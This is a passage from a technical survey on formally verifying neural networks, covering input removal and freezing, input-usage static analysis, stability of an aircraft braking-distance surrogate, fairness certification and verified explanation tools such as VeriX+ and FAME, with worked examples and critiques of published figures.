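A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. It predicts class t at x if the margin NNₜ(x) − NNⱼ(x) is positive for every other class j. Subtracting row j of the output weights from row t gives a network whose single output is this margin, so the construction for removing inputs applies to each margin separately. If the lower networks for all the margins are positive at x′, the original network predicts t for every value of the removed input.

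Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use a simpler criterion for networks with merged hidden neurons, which output an interval for each class score. The lowest possible score of class t must be at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. In their small example, one input varies and two stay fixed. The two class scores then lie in [46, 55] and [15, 22], so the first class always scores higher. They prove that if the merged network meets the criterion, the result also holds for the original network. If it doesn't, the original remains undecided, and they gradually enlarge the merged network.

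Bounding the scores separately can fail to show that one class always scores higher. Suppose the two scores are 5h + 1 and 5h, where h is a hidden neuron with values between 0 and 1. The intervals [1, 6] and [0, 5] overlap, although the first score is always higher by 1. Subtracting the weights first gives h a weight of 5 − 5 = 0, so the margin no longer depends on h. The labels "increasing" and "decreasing" should therefore be assigned after the subtraction, even though each margin then needs its own labels and bounding networks.

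Freezing also works for classifiers. If the frozen network predicts class t, and its margin over every other class j is larger than the impact of xᵢ on that margin, then no value of xᵢ changes the prediction. When only the impacts on the scores are known, the impact on the margin is at most the sum of the impacts on the scores of t and j, because in the worst case t's score falls while j's rises.

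### What the reduced network cannot express

Removing an input also removes every condition that links it to the others. If functions 8 and 11 of the device can never run together, a query on the original network can include the condition x₈ + x₁₁ ≤ 1. Once x₁₁ is removed, the upper network allows for the load of function 11 in every configuration, including those with function 8 switched on. A proof on the upper network is still valid because it covers all the allowed configurations as well as some impossible ones, but it may be harder to obtain. A violation at a point x′ in the lower network is also still real, provided the removed input has at least one allowed value at x′. Treating the two settings of function 8 separately can recover part of the condition. When function 8 is on, x₁₁ must be 0, so the original network with x₁₁ fixed at 0 is exact, and when function 8 is off, the upper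 network applies as before.

A similar loss occurs when the limit depends on the removed input. If the load must stay below 80% with function 11 off and below 90% with it on, the reduced network's inputs don't determine which limit applies, so the safe choice is to use 80% in both cases.

The bounds also depend on the removed input staying within its range. The upper network for x₂ assumes values from 0 to 10 and returns 3.41 at x₁ = 0. If x₂ reaches 20, the original returns 4.06 and the inequality fails. A switch cannot leave its range, but a temperature sensor may well report a value outside the range the engineers assumed. The problem would not show up in the reduced network, because it no longer receives that input.

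Finally, a conclusion about the device must allow for the network's prediction error. If the prediction is never wrong by more than ε, the real load is at most NN⁺(x′) + ε, but testing sampled configurations does not prove that ε holds for all of them. Rounding in the deployed network can add to the error. As an extreme case, *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to detect the order and precision of operations in their environment and change their behavior accordingly, which misled every verifier tested. An ordinary trained network is not built to do this, so for the CPU case prediction error is probably a larger concern than rounding.

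### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof about the upper network is useful only if that network bounds the original, and the program that builds it may contain errors. A checkable proof for the original must therefore also cover how the upper network was built. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a proof format with two parts. The first proves that "unsat" on the small network implies "unsat" on the original, and the second proves "unsat" on the small network. Marabou can already produce the second part, so the new work concerns the first.

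The paper develops rules for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that reduces the hidden layers. CORA deletes a group of neurons with similar ranges and adds their possible contribution to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval. In the paper's example, three neurons with ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. The checker receives the original query and the reduced network and recomputes these intervals layer by layer. Because it does not have to choose which neurons to delete and can use exact arithmetic, it can be much simpler than the program it checks.

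An ordinary network has single numbers as biases, so an interval bias must be translated before Marabou can handle it. The paper suggests either replacing the neuron's equation with two inequalities or adding a new input that ranges over the interval and feeds only that neuron. To save time, the proposed algorithm first verifies the small network without recording a proof, and produces both parts of the proof only after an "unsat" answer. The paper presents this as work in progress, and the implementation and measurements are still to come.

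Its rules delete hidden neurons, but the same calculation works for an input, whose range is already known. Deleting x₂ from the worked network turns the bias of A into the interval [−0.18, 0.52] and that of B into [−0.31, 1.19]. The output then lies in [−0.07, 103.48]. This is slightly tighter than the [−0.14, 103.48] from the lower and upper networks, because A has the same value for every neuron it feeds, whereas those networks use two separate copies of A. But if each interval becomes a new input, the network has three inputs instead of the original two, which defeats the purpose of removing x₂.

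A rule written for the upper network would avoid the intervals. The checker would need the label of each neuron and a record of which copies belong together, and it would test three things:

- Both copies of a split neuron have the original's incoming weights and bias, and their outgoing weights add up to the original's.
- Every weight that isn't zero obeys the sign rule.
- Each new bias in the first hidden layer equals the old bias plus the weight times the correct end of the removed input's range, or errs in the safe direction.

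These tests involve no case splits and take one pass through the weights. The general format would need a small change because it assumes both networks have the same input domain. The checker would also have to confirm that every allowed x yields an x′ in the reduced domain and that xᵢ stays within the range used for the constants. For a box, this means comparing a few numbers. Covering removed inputs looks feasible, although nobody has published such a rule.

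The verifier's part of the proof would be the larger obstacle. According to the 2025 paper, proofs should be smaller because merging leaves fewer neurons, but removing an input can double the number of neurons, which may make the proof much longer. Freezing inputs avoids the doubling, but the complete proof must then also prove the slack. Other work makes the verifier's part easier to handle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate steps that the conclusion does not need. Its best algorithm reduces proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) expresses the steps in exact fractions, so a small checker can confirm them without relying on the solver or its rounding.

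One can also prove a method correct once for all networks. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does this for programs that compute bounds, by reasoning about a symbolic network that stands for many concrete ones. The soundness proof for input removal is short and could be formalized in a similar way. Such a proof would cover the rewriting method but not necessarily the code that implements it. Checking each rewritten network would also catch programming errors.

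## Static analyses that find unused or low-impact inputs

Other analyses use abstract interpretation on the original program to determine whether an input matters, without building a reduced network. They apply to ordinary code as well as neural networks.

### When a program uses an input

Urban and Müller's 2018 definition of input data usage also covers programs that make random choices or may never stop. Urban (2025), in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, states it in terms of complete executions, called runs. A program uses input i if there are a run σ and a value v, different from the value of i in σ, such that every run with i = v and the same other inputs as σ has a different result from σ. Running forever counts as a result. Changing i to v therefore rules out the result of σ.

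A program that ignores its input x and returns the result of a coin toss does not use x, because both results are possible for every x. This holds even though two runs with different values of x may return different results. A program that tosses the coin only when x = 1, and otherwise returns heads, does use x, because it cannot return tails when x = 0.

Because neural networks are deterministic, the definition reduces to the strict sense of "unused" introduced earlier: NN(x) = NN(y) for all x and y in the box that differ only in their i-th entry. Trained networks rarely meet this condition, so a useful version has to allow some change in the output. An analysis can measure the size of the change or compare only the predicted classes.

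### Working backwards from the outputs

In 2024, Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, turned the yes-or-no definition into a measurement. They use two measures of what happens when input i varies and the other inputs stay fixed:

- Outcomesᵢ is the largest number of different outputs that varying i can produce.
- Rangeᵢ is the largest difference between the highest and the lowest output that varying i can produce.

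Range is the same quantity as the impact of an input. Mazzucato and colleagues show with an example that the two measures can rank inputs differently. A landing alarm takes the angle between aircraft and runway, which is −4 (badly aligned) or 1 (well aligned), and the speed, which is 1, 2 or 3. It adds the absolute value of the angle to the speed and converts the sum into a risk level from 0 to 3. The risk is always 3 when the angle is −4, but depends on the speed when the angle is 1 and can be 0, 1 or 2.

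The analysis starts from sets of outputs, called output buckets, here one for each risk level. For each bucket, it works backwards through the program and computes a set of inputs that includes every input leading to that bucket. It then removes the input under study from the description of each set:

| Bucket | Inputs that lead to it | With angle removed | With speed removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0 | angle 1, speed 1 | speed 1 | angle 1 |
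| Risk 1 | angle 1, speed 2 | speed 2 | angle 1 |
| Risk 2 | angle 1, speed 3 | speed 3 | angle 1 |
| Risk 3 | angle −4, speed 1 to 3 | speed 1 to 3 | angle −4 |

If the remaining sets of several buckets overlap, some setting of the other inputs may lead to any of these buckets, depending on the removed input. With speed removed, the sets for risks 0, 1 and 2 coincide, so speed can produce three outcomes with a range of 2. With angle removed, the set for risk 3 overlaps with each of the others, which do not overlap with one another, so angle can produce only two outcomes, but with a range of 3. Speed has the greater effect by number of outcomes, and angle by range.

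Mazzucato and colleagues prove that the result is never below the true impact if three conditions hold: the backward analysis misses no input that leads to a bucket, the buckets together cover every possible output, and the program that computes the measure from the overlaps is sound. The bound may be too high, because the computed input sets can be larger than the true ones and overlap where the true ones do not.

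The same program with a continuous angle from −4 to 4 shows how this happens. Risk depends on the absolute value of the angle, so high-risk inputs lie at both ends of the range. The analysis describes the inputs for each risk level with a convex shape, which must also include everything between them. These shapes all overlap, so both inputs get a range of 3. When the analysis treats negative and positive angles separately, the bound for speed falls to 2, which is exact. Athavale and colleagues warn that splitting the input under study misses pairs with one value in each part, but the bound for angle is still valid here because no two risk levels differ by more than 3.

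The width of the buckets limits how small an impact the analysis can prove. If one output in a bucket is possible, the analysis treats every output in that bucket as possible. Even an input with a small effect will usually push a continuous output across a bucket boundary for some values of the other inputs, and the bound is then at least two bucket widths. Proving that a function shifts the CPU load by at most one percentage point would therefore take buckets no wider than half a point. A load between 0% and 100% would need 200 buckets, each with its own backward analysis.

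### Results on ordinary programs

Mazzucato and colleagues tested their tool on small programs and mention neural networks only as future work. One program reconstructs a calculation from "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics article by Reinhart and Rogoff. The program averages growth rates within each of four countries, then averages the four results. Norway contributes a single observation, so it has as much weight as three or four observations from another country. With growth rates between −20% and 20% and buckets one point wide, the tool gives Norway's observation a range of 10, each Portuguese one 5, each American one 3 and each British one 2.

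The ranking correctly puts Norway first, but some of the numbers cannot be right. If all other growth rates are zero, changing one British observation from −20 to 20 moves the final average from −1.25 to 1.25. The range is at least 2.5, so a bound of 2 is unsound. Portugal and the United States enter the printed program in the same way, with three observations each, yet they get different bounds. Either the table contains errors or the tool analyzed a slightly different program, but neither would affect the soundness theorem.

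A second program, which a language model wrote during an OpenAI presentation, computes one person's share of the cost of a trip. It divides the price of the accommodation (500 to 2,000 euros) by the number of friends (2 to 10) and adds the price of a flight (50 to 1,000 dollars, at 0.92 euros per dollar). The exact impacts are easy to work out by hand:

| Input | Exact impact | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
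| Flight price | 874 | 1,709 |
| Number of friends | 800 | 999 |
| Accommodation price | 750 | 1,099 |

All three bounds are high enough, but they put the last two inputs in the wrong order. Loose bounds may have had the same effect for the 13 device functions. The 100-wide buckets can add less than 200 to a bound, so most of the excess for the flight price must come from the backward analysis. The example also breaks one of the conditions for soundness, because the buckets end at 1,900 euros and the highest possible share is 1,920.

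The largest reported application of the quantitative analysis is in cryptography, where it measures the impact of inputs on a program's running time instead of its result. If secret numbers affect how long a calculation takes, an attacker may be able to infer them from the time. Urban reports an analysis of S2N-Bignum, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Its routines have 272 input variables, 179 of which hold numerical data that should not affect the running time. The analysis proved an impact of zero for all 179, and for another 8. This is a stronger result than the examples with bounds, because a proven impact of zero is exact.

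### Whether altitude can change a landing decision

For classification networks, Urban weakens the condition in the other way. A network has global prediction stability with respect to an input if changing only that input never changes the predicted class anywhere in the box. The scores may change as long as the same class keeps the highest score.

In a collaboration with Airbus, Urban applies this condition to networks that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. These networks are surrogates for a calculation that needs more time and computing power. The cockpit warning compares the estimated braking distance with the runway length and recommends landing or going around. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* prints the weights of a toy version with four hidden layers of three neurons. Its inputs are weight, temperature,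 altitude, speed, wind and slope, each scaled to [−1, 1]. One output is the runway length minus the predicted braking distance, and the other is its negative. The network recommends landing when the first output is larger.

Urban first checks an ordinary safety property, that with a runway length of 2,500 the network always recommends landing. The first output minus the second must then stay positive:

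| Analysis | Bounds on the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −6,171 to 5,000 | false alarm |
| Symbolic | −6,171 to 5,000 | false alarm |
| DeepPoly (linear bounds) | −1,425 to 9,072 | false alarm |
| Symbolic and DeepPoly combined | 670 to 5,000 | proved |

The symbolic analysis writes neurons as expressions in the inputs but introduces a new variable at every ReLU whose state is undecided. The combined analysis runs it alongside DeepPoly and keeps the tighter bounds at each neuron, then uses them to compute bounds for later layers. The exact minimum of the difference, calculated from the printed weights, is about 1,272, and even the successful analysis gives a bound far from this value.

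To examine stability, Urban changes the runway length to 1,864 and asks whether varying only the altitude can change the recommendation. Answering this means comparing pairs of runs, which is what "hyper" in the title refers to. A purely backward analysis would have to consider up to 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of active and inactive neurons, so the method starts with a forward analysis.

The analysis divides the ranges of the other five inputs into smaller boxes and keeps the full altitude range in each. If the forward bounds allow only one recommendation in a box, altitude cannot change the recommendation there. For every other box, the analysis records which ReLUs are certainly active, certainly inactive or undecided, and groups boxes with the same pattern. For each pattern, it then works backwards from each recommendation, splitting only the undecided ReLUs into cases. Finally, it removes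 altitude from the resulting input sets and raises an alarm if a set for "land" overlaps with one for "go around".

The alarm is real here because changing only the altitude can change the network's recommendation. Urban gives a pair of inputs with weight, temperature, speed and wind at their highest values and slope at its lowest. The network recommends landing at the lowest altitude and going around at the highest. The printed weights give braking distances of about 1,656.1 and 1,864.15, so altitude has an impact of at least 208 on the predicted distance. With the other inputs fixed at these values, a difference network would return exactly 208, because the effects of altitude do not conflict.

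Despite this large impact, altitude rarely changes the recommendation. The second distance is the largest that the network predicts anywhere in the box, and it exceeds the runway length by only 0.15, so the network recommends going around only in a tiny region at this one corner. Calculating from the weights, altitude can change the recommendation for about 2 in 10²⁰ of the settings of the other five inputs. Random tests would practically never find such a setting, but testing the box's 64 corners would. The verdict "not stable" needs to be reported with the size of the affected region, because the verdict would be the same if altitude changed half of all recommendations.

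### How much of the input space the analysis covers

Two settings limit the work. One is the smallest width to which the analysis may divide an input's range, and the other is the number of undecided ReLUs it accepts in a box before the backward step. It leaves a box unanalyzed if the box has too many undecided ReLUs and cannot be divided further. Urban reports the analyzed share of the input space for the braking network, here with inputs divided in a fixed order:

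| Smallest width | Undecided ReLUs accepted | Intervals | DeepPoly | Symbolic and DeepPoly combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46.9% in 0.08 s | 68.8% in 0.26 s | 90.6% in 0.26 s |
| 1 | 6 | 46.9% in 0.16 s | 68.8% in 0.51 s | 90.6% in 0.35 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 76.9% in 8.88 s | 100% in 2.60 s | 100% in 2.10 s |
| 0.5 | 6 | 84.4% in 64.67 s | 100% in 2.65 s | 100% in 2.10 s |

With a smallest width of 1, the analysis can halve each of the five ranges once, giving 32 boxes. The shares in the first two rows correspond to 15, 22 and 29 of these boxes. With the smaller width, the more precise analyses also finish sooner than interval analysis, because they leave fewer boxes to divide and fewer ReLUs to split into cases.

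A box counts as analyzed if the analysis reached a result for it, even if that result is that altitude matters there. The share proved stable therefore cannot exceed the share analyzed. For this network, both shares are practically 100% at the finer setting, although the network as a whole fails the stability test.

The order in which the analysis divides the inputs also matters. The ReCIPH heuristic divides the input with the largest coefficient in the linear bounds on the output. In the first step, slope has a coefficient of −309 and speed one of 293, while weight, temperature and wind have at most 17. With a minimum width of 1, ReCIPH raises DeepPoly's share from 68.8% to 87.5% and cuts its time by more than half. Paulsen and colleagues use bounds on gradients to choose which input to divide in a similar way.

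Dividing a box does not always tighten the bounds. On the whole box, DeepPoly bounds the network's first output between −1,362 and 3,886. On one of the smaller boxes, the bounds widen to −2,159 and 4,480. For each undecided ReLU, DeepPoly uses one of two lines as a lower bound, depending on the neuron's range. In a smaller box it may use a different line, which can loosen the bounds in later layers. Plain intervals never give wider bounds on a smaller box.

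Larger networks take far longer. Urban gives these results for the symbolic analysis:

| ReLUs | Share analyzed, whole input space | Time | Time for 1% of the input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 61.3% | 10 h 25 min | 3 min 41 s |
| 320 | 24.2% | 9 h 42 min | 21 min |
| 1,280 | 0% | over 13 h | 3 h 32 min |

When restricted to 1% of the input space, the analysis covered that whole region, even for the largest network. This restriction is an option for a device that operates in a known narrow range, but the result is not enough to show that an input is irrelevant everywhere. Urban does not give results for the combined analysis on these networks. The combined analysis might cover more of the input space, as its advantage on the braking network suggests.

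### Sensitive attributes

Fairness certification also checks whether an input can affect a network's decision, but the input is a sensitive attribute. For example, if a network decides on loans and changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision, the network is globally stable with respect to sex. Urban, Christakis, Wüstholz and Zhang developed the combination of forward and backward analysis for this purpose in 2020, in the tool Libra. Mazzucato and Urban added the combined symbolic and DeepPoly analysis in 2021, also for fairness. The braking case uses these methods with altitude in place of the sensitive attribute.

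Few trained networks are likely to pass such a test on the whole input space, so the certified share is more informative. It is the share of the input space in which the attribute provably cannot change the decision. Suppose the network approves a loan when

income − 5 − 0.5s > 0,

where income ranges from 0 to 10 and s is 0 or 1. The attribute s changes the decision only for incomes above 5 and up to 5.5. An exact analysis would certify 95% of the input space and return the remaining interval as the region where the network is biased. A proof that s has an impact of at most 0.5 gives less. Freezing s at 0 and using the impact as slack leaves all incomes between 4.5 and 5.5 undecided, so it certifies only 90%. A one-sided slack, as in the previous section, would recover the other 5%.

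Network size also limits the share of the input space that can be certified. If fairness queries behave like the stability queries above, the symbolic analysis could certify at most 61.3% of it for a network with 80 ReLUs and 24.2% for one with 320. The rest would be partly biased and partly unanalyzed, and a useful report has to list these separately.

A certified share of 95% refers to the volume of the box, so it does not show that 95% of applicants are safe from bias. Real applicants may be concentrated near the threshold, where a small change in the score can reverse the decision. Other inputs may also carry information about the attribute. A network proven to ignore the sex input can still treat men and women differently on average if it uses occupation.

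### Exact and bounded irrelevance in one definition

Abstract non-interference, a concept from computer security, covers several of these conditions. It uses one function η to select what counts as the same input and another function ρ to select what an observer sees of the output. The condition is

η(x) = η(y) implies ρ(NN(x)) = ρ(NN(y)).

In the braking case, η drops the altitude and ρ keeps only the recommendation. If ρ keeps the whole output, the condition means that altitude is unused. The partial version allows the two outputs to differ by at most ε. If ε = T and η drops xᵢ, the partial version means that xᵢ is insignificant for the threshold T.

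Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, replace the fixed tolerance with one that grows with the distance between the inputs. The distance between the selected properties of two outputs may be at most k times the distance between the selected properties of the inputs. If η drops xᵢ, two inputs that differ only in xᵢ have distance zero, so their outputs must agree exactly, however large k is. A bounded impact needs a different choice. Their definition allows infinite distances and requires only that the distance from an input to itself be zero. Let η and ρ keep everything, and let two inputs that differ in any entry other than xᵢ be infinitely far apart, which places no condition on their outputs. The remaining pairs then give three familiar conditions:

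| Distance between inputs that differ only in xᵢ | Constant k | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | xᵢ is unused |
| 1 | T | the impact of xᵢ is at most T |
| the size of the change in xᵢ | L | L is a Lipschitz bound for xᵢ |

Campion and colleagues do not discuss this distance, but it satisfies their definition. They also give rules for proving the property from a program's individual commands.

### What each method provides

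A difference network produces one number, a bound on the largest effect anywhere in the box. The static analyses for stability and fairness divide the box into regions where the input can change the decision, regions where it cannot, and regions they leave undecided. This division is more useful when an input matters only in rare cases, as altitude does in the braking network. These analyses also compare decisions directly, so an input with a large effect on the score can still pass if the score stays far from the threshold.

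Input data usage and its quantitative version apply to code with branches and loops. Suppose a program uses one sensor reading to compute several inputs of a network. We learn little about the sensor by removing one of these inputs, but a usage analysis can follow the reading through the code. Urban describes such pipelines, with a usage analysis for the pre-processing and a fairness analysis for the network.

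A difference network gives a bound in the units of the output, such as percentage points of CPU load, and any verifier for ReLU networks can compute it. The bucket analysis could give a similar bound, but only as precisely as its buckets allow, and nobody has reported results for it on neural networks. The two halves of the difference network are also reduced networks that engineers can reuse for later questions. Most of the static analyses certify that an input is irrelevant but do not build a smaller network.

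When the certificate covers the whole box, an engineer can get a smaller network by freezing the input at any allowed value. The predicted class stays the same for every setting of the other inputs, so any later proof about the predicted class of one network also holds for the other, without slack. When the certificate covers only part of the box, the frozen network is reliable only in that part. Elsewhere, the engineer can keep the original network or use the upper and lower networks.

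## Inputs that cannot change one particular prediction

Altitude can change the braking network's recommendation, but for almost every setting of the other inputs it does not. Research on formal explanations covers this narrower kind of irrelevance, where an input cannot change one particular prediction, usually the class of a single image.

### What an abductive explanation guarantees

Let x be an input vector and t the class that the network predicts for it, and let each input vary by up to ε from its value in x. An abductive explanation is a set S of inputs such that, if the inputs in S keep their values from x, the network predicts t whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. The inputs in S are called fixed and the others free. The free inputs are irrelevant, but only for this prediction and this ε. If the network has a numerical output, that output must instead stay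 within a tolerance δ of its original value, NN(x).

The set of all inputs always satisfies this definition, so an explanation is informative only if it is small. An explanation is minimal if freeing any one of its inputs breaks the guarantee. A prediction can have several minimal explanations of different sizes. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs where it is enough to fix either the first alone or the second and third together, but not the second or third alone. Both explanations are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible. Finding the smallest one can require searching exponentially many sets, so most tools compute a minimal one instead.

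### Testing one input at a time

The basic procedure needs only a verifier and an order in which to go through the inputs. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) starts with no free inputs. For each input in turn, it uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the prediction can change when this input and all the inputs freed so far vary together. If Marabou proves that it cannot, the input becomes free. Otherwise it stays fixed, and the counterexample shows how a change in this input and the free ones leads to another class. In the paper's example with nine inputs, the procedure fixes inputs 4, 5 and 8, which form the explanation, and frees the rest.

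One pass is enough to reach a minimal explanation, because an input that cannot be added to the set of free inputs still cannot be added after the set grows. The pass takes one verifier call per input, or 784 calls for a 28-by-28-pixel image. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, Wu and colleagues needed 175 seconds per image on average and ended with 181 fixed pixels. On traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, with ε at 0.5%, they needed 854 seconds and ended with 357 fixed pixels.

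These sizes depend on the order in which VeriX tests the pixels. It first estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, by blacking the pixel out or inverting it, and starts with the pixels that affect the prediction least. A random order left 294 pixels fixed on MNIST instead of 181. The sizes also depend on the verifier. With DeepPoly, which is sound but incomplete, the MNIST explanations took 106 seconds and contained 331 pixels. They still guarantee the prediction, but they are no longer minimal, because some pixels stay fixed only because DeepPoly fails to prove that they can vary without changing the prediction.

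The successor, VeriX+, makes fewer and better-chosen calls. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed three things:

- **The order.** They let each pixel vary alone, compute a lower bound on the score of the predicted class, and start with the pixels whose bound is highest. Unlike blacking a pixel out, this takes ε into account.
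- **The batches.** They test half of the remaining pixels in a single call. If the call fails, they divide that half again. For a given order, this leads to the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one.
- **The classes.** A change of prediction means that some other class overtakes t. They test the class with the second-highest score first, because a failure there makes the remaining tests unnecessary.

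Testing in batches saves calls only if many consecutive pixels in the order are irrelevant. Two calls are enough if all 784 pixels are free, but if all have to stay fixed, the printed algorithm takes about 1,300, more than the simple procedure. In practice, the average time for a convolutional network on MNIST fell from 439 to 42 seconds, and the explanation size from 106 to 101 pixels. For one on GTSRB, with ε at 1%, the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the size from 569 to 356 pixels. The explanations are smaller entirely because of the new order.

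Methods without a verifier are much faster, but their explanations often fail to guarantee the prediction. Anchors, a widely used example, selects segments of an image by sampling. Wu and colleagues tested its explanations by replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images. The prediction stayed the same through all 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 explanations on MNIST and 15 of 100 on GTSRB. This test allows changes larger than ε, but Anchors' explanations also often fail under small changes. When Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of at most 1% of the brightness range on two datasets and 0.1% on a third, at most a quarter of the explanations guaranteed the prediction.

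### Freeing many inputs at once

VeriX+ still depends on the order of the inputs, and choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. FAME (Boumazouza and colleagues, March 2026) replaces most of the verifier calls with a calculation that covers all inputs together. It uses numbers that can be added because separate yes-or-no verdicts on individual inputs cannot be combined, as the earlier example with the sum of two inputs showed.

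The numbers come from linear bounds on the score margins. For every class j other than t, FAME computes a linear function that is never below the lead of j over t:

NNⱼ(x′) − NNₜ(x′) ≤ bⱼ + aⱼ₁(x′₁ − x₁) + … + aⱼₙ(x′ₙ − xₙ)

for every x′ in the allowed region. Class j cannot overtake t while the right side is at most zero. At x itself the right side equals bⱼ, so bⱼ has to be negative, and −bⱼ is a budget that the free inputs may use up. The most that input i can use is its worst-case contribution,

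cⱼᵢ = the largest value of aⱼᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) over the range of input i,

which is |aⱼᵢ|·ε if the input can move by ε in both directions. A set A of inputs passes the batch certificate if, for every class j,

bⱼ + the sum of cⱼᵢ over all i in A ≤ 0.

All the inputs in A can then be free at the same time. The sum is the exact maximum of the linear function when the inputs in A vary, so any looseness comes from the linear bounds, not from adding the contributions. If the bounds are so loose that some bⱼ is positive, even the empty set fails.

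No contribution is ever negative, because each input may also stay where it is. Every subset of a certified set therefore passes as well. (An appendix of the paper describes two inputs that fail the certificate separately and pass it together. With contributions defined in this way, that cannot happen.)

The remaining task is to find the largest set of inputs that stays within all the budgets. With two classes there is one budget, and taking the inputs in order of increasing contribution is optimal. With more classes, this becomes a knapsack problem with several capacities, which is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule that ranks each input by the largest share it would use of any class's budget. It then goes through the inputs from the smallest share to the largest and frees each one that still fits within every budget.

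Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs and two competing classes, and work out the first choice:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution towards class 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Contribution towards class 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Largest share of a budget | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |

Input 3 has the smallest share, so it becomes free first, followed by input 1. Together they use 3 + 2 = 5 of the 10 points for class 1 and 3 + 8 = 11 of the 20 points for class 2, so both fit within the budgets. Freeing input 2 as well would raise the total for class 1 to 12, which is over the budget, so input 2 stays fixed and is the only input in the explanation.

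The outcome depends partly on the greedy rule. Inputs 1 and 2 would also fit together, with totals of 9 and 12, and so would inputs 2 and 3, with totals of 10 and 7. Any two of the three inputs can therefore be free, and fixing any single one gives an explanation of the same size. (Inputs 2 and 3 use the budget for class 1 completely, which leaves room for a tie. The certificate accepts ties, although the paper's definition of a safe prediction does not.)

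### Tightening the bounds

The linear bounds hold when all inputs vary at once, which makes them very loose for an image with hundreds of pixels. FAME tightens them by limiting how many inputs may vary. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer with 100 incoming weights of 1, an incoming sum of 1 at x, and ε = 0.05. If all the inputs vary, the sum can change by up to 5 either way, so the ReLU may be active or inactive. If at most ten inputs vary, the sum changes by at most 0.5, so the ReLU is certainly active and its linear bounds are exact.

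The limit, m, sets only how many inputs can vary, so the bounds hold for every choice of m inputs, and the greedy rule can still pick any of them. A larger m allows a larger batch but loosens the bounds. FAME tries every m from 1 up to the number of fixed inputs and keeps the largest batch that passes.

FAME then recomputes the bounds for a region where all the inputs freed so far may vary, along with at most m others, and looks for another batch. When no further batch passes, it tests the remaining inputs individually with linear bounds. Repetition does not help in the example with three inputs, because only input 2 is left and letting it vary restores the original region.

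The printed algorithm has a small error. It adds an input whenever the batch has at most m members, so a batch can grow to m + 1, one more than the bounds cover. Adding an input only when the batch has fewer than m members would fix this. The paper does not show whether the program has the same error.

The result is minimal only in the sense that linear bounds cannot justify freeing another input. An exact verifier might still free some of the fixed inputs, so an optional second phase passes the result to VeriX+ with Marabou. Before that, an attack takes each fixed input in turn, frees it along with the inputs already free, and searches for a counterexample. If the attack finds one, that input has to stay fixed, even if others are freed later, because freeing more inputs never removes a counterexample. VeriX+ then only has to test the inputs for which the attack failed.

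### How FAME compares with VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues ran both tools on four networks from the VeriX+ experiments, two for MNIST with ε = 0.05 and two for GTSRB with ε = 0.01. They used 100 images from each dataset and left out those on which no change within ε can alter the prediction. One network for each dataset is fully connected (FC), with only 20 hidden neurons, and the other is convolutional (CNN). The table gives the average number of fixed inputs and the average time per image, with FAME using the greedy rule.

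| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 in 13.9 s | 448 in 0.4 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 in 56.7 s | 190 in 0.5 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 in 56.2 s | 243 in 1.0 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 in 185.0 s | 379 in 1.4 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

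With repeated tightening, FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on GTSRB-CNN and about 10 on MNIST-CNN, and its explanations were smaller on three of them. An explanation from FAME can be smaller than a minimal one from VeriX+ because the two tools free inputs in different orders and so arrive at different sets. In a single round, the greedy rule was 9 to 13 times as fast as an exact solver for the knapsack problem and fixed at most about nine more inputs.

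The paper says that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations for GTSRB-FC are larger, at 333 inputs against 313. In the same row, a single round left only 243 inputs fixed, although repeating the process should never leave more fixed than one round does, because the first repetition also tries the region in which everything varies. The averages may cover different images, but the paper does not discuss the difference.

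VeriX+ also performs worse on MNIST in the FAME comparison than in its original publication. For the same two networks and the same ε, Wu and colleagues reported 180 and 101 pixels, while the FAME comparison gives VeriX+ 280 and 160. The original figures are lower even than FAME's 225 and 122. Different time limits could be the cause, but unless the discrepancy is explained, FAME's size advantage on MNIST is doubtful. Its speed advantage is better supported, because FAME's times are also well below those in the VeriX+ paper, although the computers differed.

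The exact phase adds little, as the last column shows. On MNIST-CNN it removed about nine inputs and took 28 seconds. On GTSRB-CNN it took 131 seconds and removed none, so linear bounds had already freed every input that Marabou could free. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average "distance to minimality" of 44 inputs for MNIST-FC and 104 for MNIST-CNN. These figures appear to count the inputs that VeriX+ still had to test after the attack. They cannot be the number of irrelevant inputs left over, which was below one for MNIST-FC and about nine for MNIST-CNN.

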